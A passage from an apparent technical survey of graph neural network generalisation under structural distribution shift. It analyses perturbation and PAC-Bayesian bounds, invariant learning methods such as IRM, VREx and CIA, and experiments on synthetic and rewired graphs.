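$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = (\hat{A}-I)Z, \qquad Z(T) = e^{-(I-\hat{A})T}Z(0).$$

Replacing continuous time by steps of length 1 gives back the matrix power $\hat{A}^K$. From a general inequality for matrix exponentials, they derive the bound

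$$\lVert Z'(T)-Z(T)\rVert = O\big(\lVert E\rVert\, e^{\lVert E\rVert T}\big),$$

which they contrast with a better bound for their own architecture, a combination of diffusion and attention between all pairs of nodes.

For the symmetric normalised matrix, Duhamel's formula gives a much smaller limit. It is the continuous counterpart of the difference-of-powers identity:

$$e^{-(I-\hat{A}')T}-e^{-(I-\hat{A})T} = \int_0^T e^{-(I-\hat{A}')(T-s)}\,E\,e^{-(I-\hat{A})s}\,ds.$$

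Since no eigenvalue of $\hat{A}$ or $\hat{A}'$ exceeds 1, both exponentials have norm at most 1. The integral is therefore at most $T\lVert E\rVert$, which grows linearly with diffusion time. The change also cannot exceed the length of the original features, because the eigenvalues of both exponentials lie between 0 and 1.

| Diffusion time $T$ | Actual relative change, six nodes | Linear bound | Exponential bound |
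|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 6.67 | about 5,240 |

The last column uses the full inequality, which includes a factor $T$ that the $O$ notation leaves out. For the row-normalised matrix, the same argument gives a linear bound on the change at each node, with the largest absolute row sum of $E$ in place of its spectral norm.

The exponential bound is correct, but it doesn't describe how diffusion behaves. Wu and colleagues concede that exponential growth need not occur in practice, but they point out that the error of local diffusion models grew faster than linearly with the size of the shift in their synthetic tests. This result is compatible with the linear bound because they measured squared error, which can grow with the square of $\lVert E\rVert$ if the outputs move in proportion to $\lVert E\rVert$.

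### Bounds for groups of nodes

All the bounds on output changes so far require both graphs to have the same nodes. Another line of work compares training nodes with a group of test nodes and doesn't need to match them. It begins with *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021), which considers a single fixed graph. The model computes an aggregated feature vector $g_i$ for each node, then applies an $L$-layer ReLU network to each vector separately, so SGC is a special case.

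Their central quantity is the distance from the test group to the training set,

$$\varepsilon = \max_{j\,\in\,\text{test}}\ \min_{i\,\in\,\text{train}} \lVert g_i-g_j\rVert.$$

For each test node one finds the nearest training node in terms of aggregated features, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest of these distances. The proof is PAC-Bayesian, which means that it compares the trained classifier with a random distribution of classifiers fixed before anyone has seen the training labels. With high probability over the training labels,

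$$\text{test error} \ \le\ \text{training margin loss} + O\!\left(c\,C\,\varepsilon + \frac{b\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2}{(\gamma/8)^{2/L}N^{\alpha}}\,\varepsilon^{2/L} + R_N\right).$$

The margin loss is the share of training nodes whose correct class does not lead every other class by more than $\gamma$. $C$ is the number of classes, $N$ the number of training nodes, $b$ the largest layer width, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1/4. The first term in the bracket limits how much the label probabilities can differ between a test node and its nearest training node. The second reflects the complexity of the network, and $R_N$ collects terms that vanish as $N$ grows. More training data reduce the complexity term only slowly because $\alpha$ is below 1/4. Multiplying $N$ by 10,000 increases the $N^{\alpha}$ in its denominator less than tenfold. The first term shrinks only if the new training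 nodes lie closer to the test nodes.

Four assumptions carry the result:

- The label probabilities are the same function of the aggregated features everywhere, and this function has a slope of at most $c$.
- Each training node is within $\varepsilon$ of the same number of test nodes, and no test node is within $\varepsilon$ of two training nodes.
- For random classifiers with large weights, the expected loss on the test group is rarely much higher than on the training set.
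- The aggregated features and the weights stay bounded as $N$ grows.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy, because a single remote test node increases $\varepsilon$ for all the others. With training nodes at 0 and 1 on a line and test nodes at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6, the node at 1.6 raises $\varepsilon$ to 0.6, and the test node at 0.5 is within that distance of both training nodes. Ma and colleagues say the assumption is stronger than necessary and that they keep it for simplicity. The third assumption is more troubling, because for some classifiers it already includes part of what the theorem is meant to prove, namely that test loss stays close to training loss.

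The resulting number can also be far too large to be useful. In a CSBM graph with $h = 0.8$, 20 neighbours per node, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and 128 features with noise of variance 1, the slope $c$ is about 3.7. Two nodes of the same class typically lie about 3.6 apart after averaging, but even a distance of 1 would put $cC\varepsilon$ above 7, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Experiments supported the qualitative prediction better. Ma and colleagues divided the test nodes of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed into five equal groups by distance to the training set. Over 40 random splits, accuracy fell with distance for all four kinds of graph neural network, except for one kind on Cora. Grouping the nodes by degree or PageRank produced no consistent trend. Accuracy also fell with distance for a network that ignores the edges, probably because nearby nodes have similar features. On Cora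 and Pubmed, adding independent noise to the features removed this trend for the edge-free network but not for the graph networks.

### Homophily and the mix of neighbour classes

The first assumption of Ma and colleagues rules out concept shift. Under such a shift, two nodes with $h$ of 0.8 around one and 0.2 around the other can have the same neighbourhood average, and so a distance of zero, but nearly opposite label probabilities.

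Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, add a term for this case. They assume a CSBM in which all groups of nodes have the same two class means and the same degree distribution but can differ in homophily. The model averages over one hop. In place of $cC\varepsilon$, their bound contains

$$\frac{C\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,\big(\varepsilon+\Delta\,|h_{\text{train}}-h_{\text{test}}|\big),$$

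where $\Delta$ is the distance between the class means and $\sigma$ describes the spread of the aggregated features. The new part measures how differently the same neighbourhood average relates to the label in the two groups. Mao and colleagues also report that accuracy on real graphs falls as the two differences grow.

The lemma behind the new part bounds the difference in class probability between two nodes with the same aggregated feature, but the bound is too low for some nodes. With $\Delta = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and homophilies of 0.50 and 0.51, the bound is 0.016. Bayes' rule gives a difference of 0.020 for a feature two standard deviations from the midpoint, and a larger difference for more extreme features. The lemma is therefore more reliable as a description of typical nodes than as a strict bound for all nodes.

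With more than two classes, homophily doesn't show which other classes a node's neighbours belong to. Theorem 4.4 in the 2024 paper on invariant learning by Wang and colleagues includes this information. In their random-graph model, half of each node's features have the same class means in every environment, while the other half are spurious features whose class means depend on the environment. The bound on test error adds three main terms to the training margin loss.

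One term is again the distance $\varepsilon$, here multiplied by a factor for how far apart the classes are. Another adds up, over all classes, how far the means of the spurious features move between training and test. This is a shift in features, and it can be present even if no edge changes. The third term measures the difference in the mix of neighbour classes:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\ \underset{i\,\in\,\text{train},\ j\,\in\,\text{test}}{\text{average}}\ \sum_{c}\sum_{c'\neq c}\big|\,p_j(c'\mid c)-p_i(c'\mid c)\,\big|.$$

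Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the feature noise, and $p_i(c'\mid c)$ is the share of node $i$'s neighbours that belong to class $c'$ if $i$ belongs to class $c$. Suppose computer-vision papers in the training graph have 60% of their links within their own field, 30% to robotics and 10% to statistics, and the robotics and statistics shares are swapped in the test graph. Homophily is 0.6 in both graphs, so the homophily term of Mao and colleagues is zero, but the inner sum for this class is $|0.1-0.3|+|0.3-0.1| = 0.4$. With only two classes, the share of neighbours from the other class is one minus the node's homophily, so the inner sum becomes the difference in homophily.

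This term matters because the averaged features depend directly on the mix of classes among a node's neighbours. In the example, the average for a vision paper moves by 0.2 times the difference between the statistics mean and the robotics mean. A classifier trained on the old averages can then misclassify the paper, even though its own features and its homophily have not changed.

Part of the term also does not come from the shift, because the term compares individual nodes, and even nodes in the same environment have different neighbours. With two classes, 20 neighbours per node and $h = 0.8$ in both environments, the average difference is about 0.10. It rises to about 0.21 if $h$ falls to 0.6 in the test graph.

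The theorem keeps Ma and colleagues' assumptions about disjoint groups of nearby test nodes and about the loss of random classifiers. It also requires equally common classes, perpendicular class means of equal length, and a single averaging step, but it derives the label probabilities from the random-graph model instead of assuming that they are the same function of the aggregated features everywhere. Its informal statement includes an unspecified additive constant, so it identifies quantities that can contribute to the error but doesn't predict an error rate.

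### What an upper bound cannot show

An upper bound can prove that a shift is harmless. In the six-node example at depth 1, every training output is 1 or −1, and the row-sum version of the bound limits the change at each node to 2/3, so no output can change sign. At depth 2 the limit is 1.33 and the bound no longer rules out a sign change, although all six predictions remain correct on the ring even at depth 3.

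A large bound does not prove that a shift is harmful, partly because it measures the size of a change and not its direction. On a CSBM graph with 20 neighbours per node and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, raising $h$ from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the expected class signal after one step by the same amount as lowering it to 0.7. Accuracy rises from 98% to 99.9% when $h$ increases and falls to 91% when it decreases. Proving that accuracy must fall requires an exact calculation or a lower bound on the error.

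Bounds cannot rank models either, because the model with the smaller bound may have the higher error. Even the measured change in outputs can be a poor predictor of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added or deleted the edge between each of 1,000 node pairs in Cora and tested a trained network that sums over neighbours instead of averaging. Random alterations changed the outputs by 974 on average (in Frobenius norm) and lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 71.8%. Alterations chosen to maximise the worst-case change in outputs changed them by 16,901, about 17 times as much, but lowered accuracy only to 73.8%.

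## A causal model of several environments and the failure of invariant training

The bounds describe how a new graph can affect a trained network. If the training data come from several environments, one can also train the network to rely only on relations that hold in all of them. Invariant learning is based on this idea, but on graphs its standard methods barely improve on ordinary training. Wang and colleagues (2024) built a causal model to explain why.

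### How the model generates labels and features

Each node has a stable feature, which helps to cause the labels, and a spurious feature, which depends on the labels. In environment $e$, the columns of labels $Y^e$ and spurious features $X_2^e$ are

$$Y^e = (\hat{A}^e)^k X_1 + n_1, \qquad X_2^e = (\hat{A}^e)^m\, Y^e + n_2 + \varepsilon^e.$$

$X_1$ is the column of stable features, and $\hat{A}^e$ is the normalised adjacency matrix of the environment, so the edges can differ between environments. Stable features influence labels over $k$ hops, and labels influence spurious features over $m$ hops. $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. $\varepsilon^e$ is a disturbance specific to the environment, which makes the link between spurious features and labels unreliable. In a citation network, the words in a paper and in its neighbours might determine its subject, while the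 keywords that a platform adds later depend on the subject and on how the platform assigns keywords.

The labels are numbers, so the task is regression. The network is the linear model with separate weights for a node's neighbours and for the node itself, with one branch for each feature. A layer is an ordinary averaging step if both its weights are 1, and it passes on the node's own value if the neighbour weight is 0. In the second case the value is also scaled, because a self-loop's entry in $\hat{A}$ is one divided by the degree, but the proofs omit this factor. The weights thus determine $s$, the number of hops that the stable branch aggregates.

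The output is $\theta_1$ times the stable branch plus $\theta_2$ times the spurious branch. The ideal predictor has $s = k$, $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$. Ordinary training (ERM) does not find it, because the spurious feature contains information about the noise $n_1$ in the label, so using this feature lowers the training loss.

### Why IRM and VREx succeed without a graph

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. That problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the average loss. Variance-risk extrapolation (VREx) penalises differences in loss between environments. With $R_e$ for the loss in environment $e$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the two objectives are

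$$\text{IRM:}\quad \mathbb{E}_e\Big[R_e + \beta\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \text{VREx:}\quad \mathbb{E}_e[R_e] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e[R_e].$$

The number $w$ multiplies the network's output. IRM's penalty is zero if slightly scaling the output up or down would not reduce the expected loss in any environment. For squared error and output $f$, this means that $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ in every environment.

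Without a graph, the model reduces to $Y = X_1 + n_1$ and $X_2 = Y + n_2 + \varepsilon^e$. Suppose $X_1$ has mean square 1 and $\varepsilon^e$ has variance $\sigma_e^2$. Over many nodes, the average loss of $\theta_1X_1+\theta_2X_2$ is

$$R_e = (\theta_1+\theta_2-1)^2 + (1-\theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2 + \theta_2^2\sigma_e^2.$$

Only the last term differs between environments. VREx's penalty is therefore zero only if $\theta_2 = 0$, and the average loss then gives $\theta_1 = 1$. IRM's condition becomes

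$$(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2(2+\sigma_e^2) = \theta_1 + 2\theta_2.$$

Subtracting the conditions for two environments leaves $\theta_2^2(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2) = 0$, so the spurious weight must again be zero. The stable weight can then be 0 or 1, and the average loss rules out 0.

With noise variances of 0.5 and 1.5 in the two training environments, ERM gives the spurious feature a weight of 1/3. ERM's losses are 0.61 and 0.72, compared with 1 for the stable predictor. If the variance rises to 10 in a test environment, ERM's loss is 1.67 and the stable predictor's is still 1.

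### The wrong number of hops

Now suppose there is a graph, the spurious weight is zero, and the stable branch aggregates $s$ hops. Apart from the useless solution $\theta_1 = 0$, IRM's condition requires

$$\theta_1 = \frac{\big((\hat{A}^e)^k X_1\big)^\top (\hat{A}^e)^s X_1}{\big\lVert(\hat{A}^e)^s X_1\big\rVert^2}.$$

If $s = k$, the right-hand side is 1 in every environment. Otherwise it generally depends on the graph.

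Take the triangles and the ring of the six-node example as two training environments, with the features 1 and −1 as the stable feature, $k = 1$ and $s = 2$. Averaging changes nothing on the triangles, so the best weight there is 1. On the ring, the labels of $a$, $b$ and $c$ without noise are 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and their two-hop averages are 1/3, 5/9 and 1/3. The other class has the same values with the opposite sign, so the best weight is

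$$\frac{1/9+5/9+1/9}{1/9+25/81+1/9} = \frac{7/9}{43/81} = \frac{63}{43} \approx 1.47.$$

No single non-zero weight meets IRM's condition on both graphs. A two-layer GCN cannot avoid the problem, because its depth is fixed.

The argument is different for VREx, which requires equal losses rather than equal best weights. With two hops and a stable weight of 1.2, the loss from the wrong depth is 0.04 on both graphs, so the penalty is zero without any spurious feature.

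Adding the spurious feature gives the network a second weight, which lets it satisfy two conditions. For the next table, we assume that $m = 1$, that the environment noise has variance 0.5 on the triangles and 1.5 on the ring, and that the network uses the spurious feature without averaging it. The last column is a test environment.

| Predictor | Stable weight | Spurious weight | Loss, triangles | Loss, ring | Loss, ring with noise variance 10 |
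|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, stable feature only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two hops, stable feature only, lowest average loss | 1.07 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Two hops, zero IRM penalty | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| One hop, zero IRM penalty | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| One hop, zero VREx penalty | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.06 |

The last two predictors use the correct depth but still rely on the spurious feature. Their penalties are zero and their training losses are lower than the stable predictor's, so no value of $\beta$ makes the stable predictor the better solution. A change of graph can therefore cause these methods to fail even when the depth is correct.

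Invariant training fails in this example because the edges and the environment noise change together, so the graph's effect on the loss can offset the effect of the noise. If the ring with noise variance 10 were a third training environment, two environments would share a graph and differ only in noise, and both penalties would again force the spurious weight to zero. A one-hop network would then find the stable predictor, but a two-hop network would have no non-zero solution that satisfies IRM exactly.

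### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues prove that the IRM and VREx objectives have more than one solution on graphs, and that some solutions have $\theta_2 \neq 0$. The heading of the informal version, "IRMv1 and VREx will use spurious features on graphs", is a stronger claim. The theorem does not show whether or how often training reaches such a solution, or how much accuracy the model would lose. A second version of the theorem covers spurious features that are independent of the labels.

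The formal statements also cover only the penalties, not the average loss. A network that always outputs zero has no IRM penalty, and only the average loss excludes it. In the full objective, the average loss also favours the correct depth when the spurious weight is zero.

One step in the proof is wrong as written. To show that training can stay at the wrong depth, Wang and colleagues argue that the weights inside the layers receive no independent signal once the top weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ have settled. They set the derivative of a branch's output with respect to each inner weight equal to the output itself. But a layer's output is the sum of a neighbour part and a self part, and the two derivatives equal these parts. For node $b$ on the ring, the derivatives are 2/3 and 1/3, while the output is 1. The conclusion can still be true for IRM, because the two IRM solutions in the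 table have zero penalty. A penalty cannot be negative, so changing the inner weights cannot lower it.

The VREx proof has a different problem. It replaces an average of products over environments with a product of averages, which is valid if the graph terms are the same in every environment but generally not if the edges differ. The resulting equations imply that with $\theta_2 = 0$ every stable weight is a stationary point of the variance. This is false on the six nodes with two hops, where the losses from the wrong depth are 0 and 0.066 at a weight of 1, and raising the weight brings them closer together. The proof also ends with the claim that $\theta_2 = 0$ is not a solution, although the theorem lists it as one and it satisfies the equations.

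The depth-mismatch calculation for IRM does not depend on either step, so it is the most secure part of the explanation. It applies most directly to networks with a fixed number of layers.

### Aligning nodes of the same class

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is Cross-environment Intra-class Alignment (CIA). It adds a penalty on the distance between the representations of two nodes that belong to the same class but come from different environments:

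$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIA}} = \underset{e \neq e'}{\mathbb{E}}\ \underset{c}{\mathbb{E}}\ \underset{\substack{i \in e,\ j \in e' \\ y_i = y_j = c}}{\mathbb{E}}\ \lVert \phi(i)-\phi(j)\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(i)$ is the representation of node $i$ and $c$ is a class. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIA}}$. IRM and VREx compare losses, which are averages over whole environments, whereas CIA compares individual nodes. Any weight on the spurious feature lets $\varepsilon^e$ into the representations and pushes same-class nodes apart, so the penalty removes it. Wang and colleagues prove that CIA then finds the ideal predictor, including the correct depth. In this proof the average prediction loss selects the depth, a help that the theorem about IRM and VREx leaves out.

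The proof assumes that the $k$-hop causal pattern of each class is the same in every environment, which is hard to reconcile with a matrix $\hat{A}^e$ that changes. Read strictly, the assumption requires the $k$-hop averages of a class to stay the same. The six-node example violates this, because the first class has the averages 1, 1 and 1 on the triangles and 1/3, 1 and 1/3 on the ring. A fall in homophily on a CSBM graph also violates it, because the class signal after $k$ steps is proportional to $(2h-1)^k$. Read more loosely, the assumption requires only a stable rule, meaning that labels always depend on $k$ hops. IRM's depth problem then remains, but alignment also penalises the stable feature.

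The six nodes show the cost of the looser reading. With one hop and no spurious feature, the alignment penalty between the triangles and the ring is $\tfrac{8}{27}\theta_1^2$, and the average loss is $\tfrac{19}{27}(\theta_1-1)^2$ plus noise. The weight that minimises their sum is

$$\theta_1 = \frac{19}{19+8\lambda}.$$

It falls from 1 without alignment to 0.70 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.19 at $\lambda = 10$. The depth argument and the proof for CIA both apply strictly to the same pair of graphs only under a narrow kind of structural shift, in which the new edges leave each class's $k$-hop averages unchanged but alter its averages at other depths.

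### Alignment without environment labels

CIA requires an environment label for every training node, which most node-classification data lack. Localized Reweighting Alignment (CIA-LRA) instead aligns pairs of same-class nodes within a few hops of each other and gives each pair the weight

$$w_{ij} \propto \frac{r^{\text{diff}}_{ij}}{d(i,j)\; r^{\text{same}}_{ij}}.$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the number of hops between the nodes, $r^{\text{same}}_{ij}$ is the difference in their shares of same-class neighbours, and $r^{\text{diff}}_{ij}$ is the sum of the differences in their shares of neighbours from each of the other classes. Wang and colleagues take the same-class share as a sign of the stable features and the mix of other classes as a sign of the spurious ones. They also train a second network that reduces the weight of edges it scores as irrelevant.

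Suppose one computer-vision paper has 60% of its neighbours in its own field, 30% in robotics and 10% in statistics. If a second vision paper two hops away has shares of 50%, 10% and 40%, the formula gives a weight of $0.5/(2\times0.1) = 2.5$. If the second paper's shares are instead 30%, 50% and 20%, the weight is $0.3/(2\times0.3) = 0.5$. The method therefore aligns nodes most strongly when they differ in their mix of other classes, which is the quantity in the neighbour-class term of the researchers' error bound, and only weakly when they differ in homophily. With two classes, $r^{\text{diff}}$ and $r^{\text{same}}$ are equal, so the weight depends only on distance.

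### Accuracy and the size of the gains

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on twelve splits from the GOOD benchmark, six with covariate shift and six with concept shift. They used a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), each with three layers, and averaged results over three runs.

| Average test accuracy (%) | GAT, covariate | GAT, concept | GCN, covariate | GCN, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
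| ERM | 57.7 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| IRM | 57.6 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| VREx | 58.5 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| CIA | 59.7 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| CIA-LRA | 61.9 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 65.3 |

IRM and VREx stay within about 0.7 points of ERM. CIA gains 0.9 to 1.9 points over ERM and beats IRM and VREx on every split, though often by a few tenths of a point. CIA-LRA gains 2.3 to 4.6 points.

Much of CIA-LRA's gain comes from two small datasets, CBAS (a synthetic graph on which the node colours shift) and WebKB (a network of university web pages). Together they account for 79% of the total gain for GCN under concept shift and 68% for GAT under covariate shift. On the much larger arXiv graph, CIA-LRA improves on ERM by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. On the splits by degree, which are the most clearly structural, it gains 0.3 to 1.4 points on arXiv and 2.6 to 5.7 on Cora. Since the largest single gain, 12.4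 points, comes from a shift in colours, the averages are weak evidence of how well alignment handles changed edges.

The parts of CIA-LRA also contribute separately. On the four Cora splits with GAT, the full method averages 65.4%, compared with 61.1% for IRM and 61.3% for VREx. It reaches 63.4% without the network that adjusts edges and 63.2% without $r^{\text{diff}}$. Removing the edge network, which has no counterpart in the causal model, therefore removes about half of the gain over the older methods. The researchers also found that the best number of GCN layers varies between splits, which the causal model cannot explain.

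Another of their experiments changes only the penalty in EERM, an earlier method that generates altered versions of the training graph and applies a VREx penalty across them. Replacing that penalty with CIA raised EERM's accuracy from 47.3% to 57.3% on Cora's degree splits and from 60.7% to 65.0% on CBAS, but made almost no difference on WebKB. CIA without EERM's artificial environments was more accurate still on all four groups of splits, so those environments lowered accuracy even with the new penalty.

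### Collapse under strong alignment

Too much alignment erases the differences that a classifier needs. Wang and colleagues showed this on a random graph with four classes, where each node has two stable and two spurious features. With $\lambda = 0.5$, CIA's accuracy fell to the chance level of 25% after about 50 epochs (passes through the training data). By then, CIA had removed most of the spurious signal, but the stable signal was disappearing too. At epoch 50, the variance of the stable part of the representation within each class was 0.061 for $\lambda = 0.05$ and 0.011 for $\lambda = 0.5$.

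Restricting alignment to nodes one hop apart prevented the collapse. At epoch 200 under concept shift, the variance was 0.23 instead of 0.0003, and accuracy was 35% instead of 25%. On Cora and CBAS, strong alignment lowered the accuracy of both methods, but CIA's fell earlier and further than CIA-LRA's. The weight in the six-node example shrinks for the same reason. If the stable signal differs between same-class nodes, the penalty applies to it as it would to a spurious one.

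### Competing explanations

IRM's weakness may have little to do with graphs. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, point out that IRM-type methods often fail to beat well-tuned ERM in machine learning generally. They trace this to penalties that work poorly when the training environments are too similar or the network has too many parameters. Both conditions are common on graphs. The six-node example also fits their account, since adding a third environment removes its spurious solutions. Wang and colleagues' benchmark results show that IRM gains nothing but not whether the cause is these penalties or a wrong depth.

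Missing environment labels are another obstacle. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025), a paper on graph classification, abandons IRM partly for this reason. Some methods infer the environments by clustering, but the clusters may not match the real environments.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a causal model for whole graphs in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*. In their model, a stable subgraph determines the label, as a functional group can determine a property of a molecule. They argue that IRM fails because test graphs fall outside the range of the training graphs and because several kinds of spurious correlation occur at once. Their model does not transfer easily to single nodes because the neighbourhoods of nodes overlap.

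Wu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention*, put the environment itself at the centre. In their account it influences both a node's neighbourhood and its label. In a university's social network, for example, having young friends predicts an interest in basketball because young people and basketball are both common there. The correlation may not hold on LinkedIn. Their method, CaNet, estimates a hidden environment $E$ for each node and averages the predictions over a fixed distribution of environments:

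$$p(\hat{Y}\mid do(G)) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0(E)}\big[p(\hat{Y}\mid G,E)\big].$$

$G$ is the node's neighbourhood, and $do(G)$ means setting it by intervention, which cuts its link to the environment. This explanation would apply even if the network aggregated the right number of hops.

*CGRL* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the environment as a common cause, but it divides each node's representation into a within-class part and a between-class part. Training aligns the representations of nodes in the same class, as CIA does, and pushes those of different classes apart, which works against collapse. The causal diagram includes an arrow from the learned representation to the true label. This arrow is hard to interpret as causation, because the network computes the representation from data whose labels already exist.

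Lu and colleagues later tested CIA-LRA on new splits. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed with artificially shifted features, a GCN with CIA-LRA reached 97.4%, 94.2% and 90.0%, compared with 74.3%, 74.9% and 81.4% for ERM. IRM was again close to ERM. These gains are much larger than those on GOOD, but they were measured under shifts in features. On the Twitch networks, where training and test use different language communities, CIA-LRA beat ERM in ROC-AUC by 0.5 to 1.1 points with GCN and 1.3 to 2.1 with GAT. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive node above a random negative one. CaNet scored slightly higher than CIA-LRA in all six Twitch comparisons.

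CIA-LRA ran out of memory on the arXiv graph in this test, although Wang and colleagues had trained it on their version of that graph. CGRL scored higher than CIA-LRA on all the new splits and on all but one of the GOOD comparisons. The exception was CBAS under concept shift with GCN, where CIA-LRA scored 94.5% and CGRL 85.3%. The CIA-LRA figures for GOOD are the same as those in the original paper, so they are not an independent replication.

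## Experiments on synthetic and deliberately rewired graphs

The benchmark splits used to test invariant training often change features and edges together, so a loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to the edges alone. In a synthetic experiment, the researcher can keep the features fixed and choose which edges change. But changing one setting often alters several structural properties at once, and the correct labels may change along with the edges.

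### Block models with changed edge probabilities

Wu and colleagues used block-model graphs with 1,000 nodes each to test their exponential bound for diffusion. Every node has a hidden number between 0 and 1, and nodes with similar numbers form a block. For each of three kinds of shift, they generated twelve graphs whose settings change in equal steps from one graph to the next. The first graph is for training, the second for validation and the other ten for testing. The same rules produce the features and labels in every graph, and the task is to predict a number for each node.

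The three shifts are named homophily, density and block shift, but each changes more than one property. The table gives the published settings and the expected values that follow from them.

| | Training graph | Last graph, homophily shift | Last graph, density shift | Last graph, block shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge probability within a block | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Edge probability between blocks | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
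| Number of blocks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Average degree | 28 | 65 | 119 | 16 |
| Share of edges within blocks | 71% | 31% | 32% | 40% |
| Block signal left after one averaging step | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The density shift adds the same amount to the within-block and between-block edge probabilities, which lowers the share of edges within blocks almost as much as the homophily shift does. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of homophily from that of degree. Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor would have changed density alone.

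Wu and colleagues compared three local diffusion models, which pass information only along edges, with a model that ignores edges and passes information between all pairs of nodes. They also tested two versions of their own architecture, which combines both methods. The error of all three local models grew faster than linearly with the difference between the training and test graphs. The combined architecture's error stayed low throughout, while the model that ignores edges had a stable but higher error.

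This growth is compatible with the linear bound if the error is squared, as the main text states, although a table in the appendix lists its square root. Even with the square root, the curve can bend upwards without violating the bound, because a linear upper bound limits only the curve's height.

The horizontal axis is also hard to interpret, because it includes random variation between graphs. If two graphs are generated independently with the training settings, the difference between their normalised matrices has a spectral norm of about 0.52, even when every node stays in the same block. The largest homophily shift raises this only to about 0.60. For the plain adjacency matrices, the values are about 14 and 39.

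The labels favour the combined architecture because each one is the sum of two outputs, one from a randomly weighted two-layer GCN on the graph and one from a global attention layer that ignores the edges. A local model cannot compute the attention output directly. It can only approximate it through the edges of the training graph, and the approximation can fail when the edges change. The results show that local averaging can fail under these shifts, but the ranking of the models may depend heavily on how the labels were built.

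### Replacing edges and removing them

Another way to control the size of a shift is to replace a chosen share of the edges at random. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* did this for graph classification, where each whole graph has one label, by deleting some edges and inserting equally many new ones. It used two versions of Motif, a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on a small pattern inside the graph, and Graph-SST2, a dataset of text graphs. On all three, accuracy and the length of the network's representation vectors both fell as the share of replaced edges rose.

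Part of the accuracy lost on Motif may be due to incorrect labels rather than the network. If a pattern has six edges and 20% of all edges change, the chance that all six remain unchanged is about $0.8^6$, or 26%. Many altered graphs would then keep a label that no longer describes them.

The researchers attribute the shorter vectors to the weight matrices, which respond strongly to only a few directions, and suggest that shifted inputs line up less well with those directions. Degree could also contribute, because the networks they analyse add up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, so their outputs depend on how many walks the graph contains. For example, a star with four edges has 20 two-step walks, while a path with four edges has 14. Randomly replacing edges tends to break up hubs, which would shorten the vectors even if their directions did not change. Training a plain network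 to produce longer vectors hardly changed its accuracy, so lengthening them is not enough on its own.

For node classification, the block-model formulas predict that replacing edges with random ones lowers accuracy more than removing them. In a graph with two equal classes, replacing a share $s$ of the edges multiplies $2h-1$ by $1-s$, and the class signal after $K$ steps by $(1-s)^K$. Random removal lowers the degree but leaves homophily unchanged on average. With 20 neighbours, $h = 0.8$ and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the one-step classifier is 98% accurate. Removing 30% of the edges lowers this to 96%, and replacing 30% lowers it to 92%.

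Wang, Cerviño and Ribeiro (2025), in *Generalization of Graph Neural Networks is Robust to Model Mismatch*, trained networks on the arXiv citation graph and then deleted up to 30% of its edges at random. For networks with three or four layers, the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered graph stayed within about 7 percentage points. This is evidence that the networks tolerate missing edges, but not that they tolerate added edges between nodes of different classes.

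### From one family of random graphs to another

A more demanding test is to train on one family of graphs and test on another. *Graph Neural Networks for Scalable and Transferable Node Centrality Approximation* (Sana, Mantica and Imbrici, 2026) does this with networks that rank nodes by betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on shortest paths between other nodes, or by closeness, which is high if a node is few hops from the rest of the graph. It scores the predicted order with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the order is exactly right and about 0 if it is random.

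All graphs have 200 nodes. The main training graphs are Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of an edge, here 0.15. The first group of test graphs is scale-free, with a few hubs that have many edges. Graphs in the second group consist of communities of about 20 nodes, with an edge probability of 0.3 inside a community and 0.05 between communities.

| Kendall's $\tau$ | Erdős–Rényi | Scale-free | Communities |
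|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness, trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs | 0.861 | 0.811 | 0.552 |
| Betweenness, trained on all three families | 0.878 | 0.920 | 0.861 |
| Betweenness, ranking by degree without a network | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
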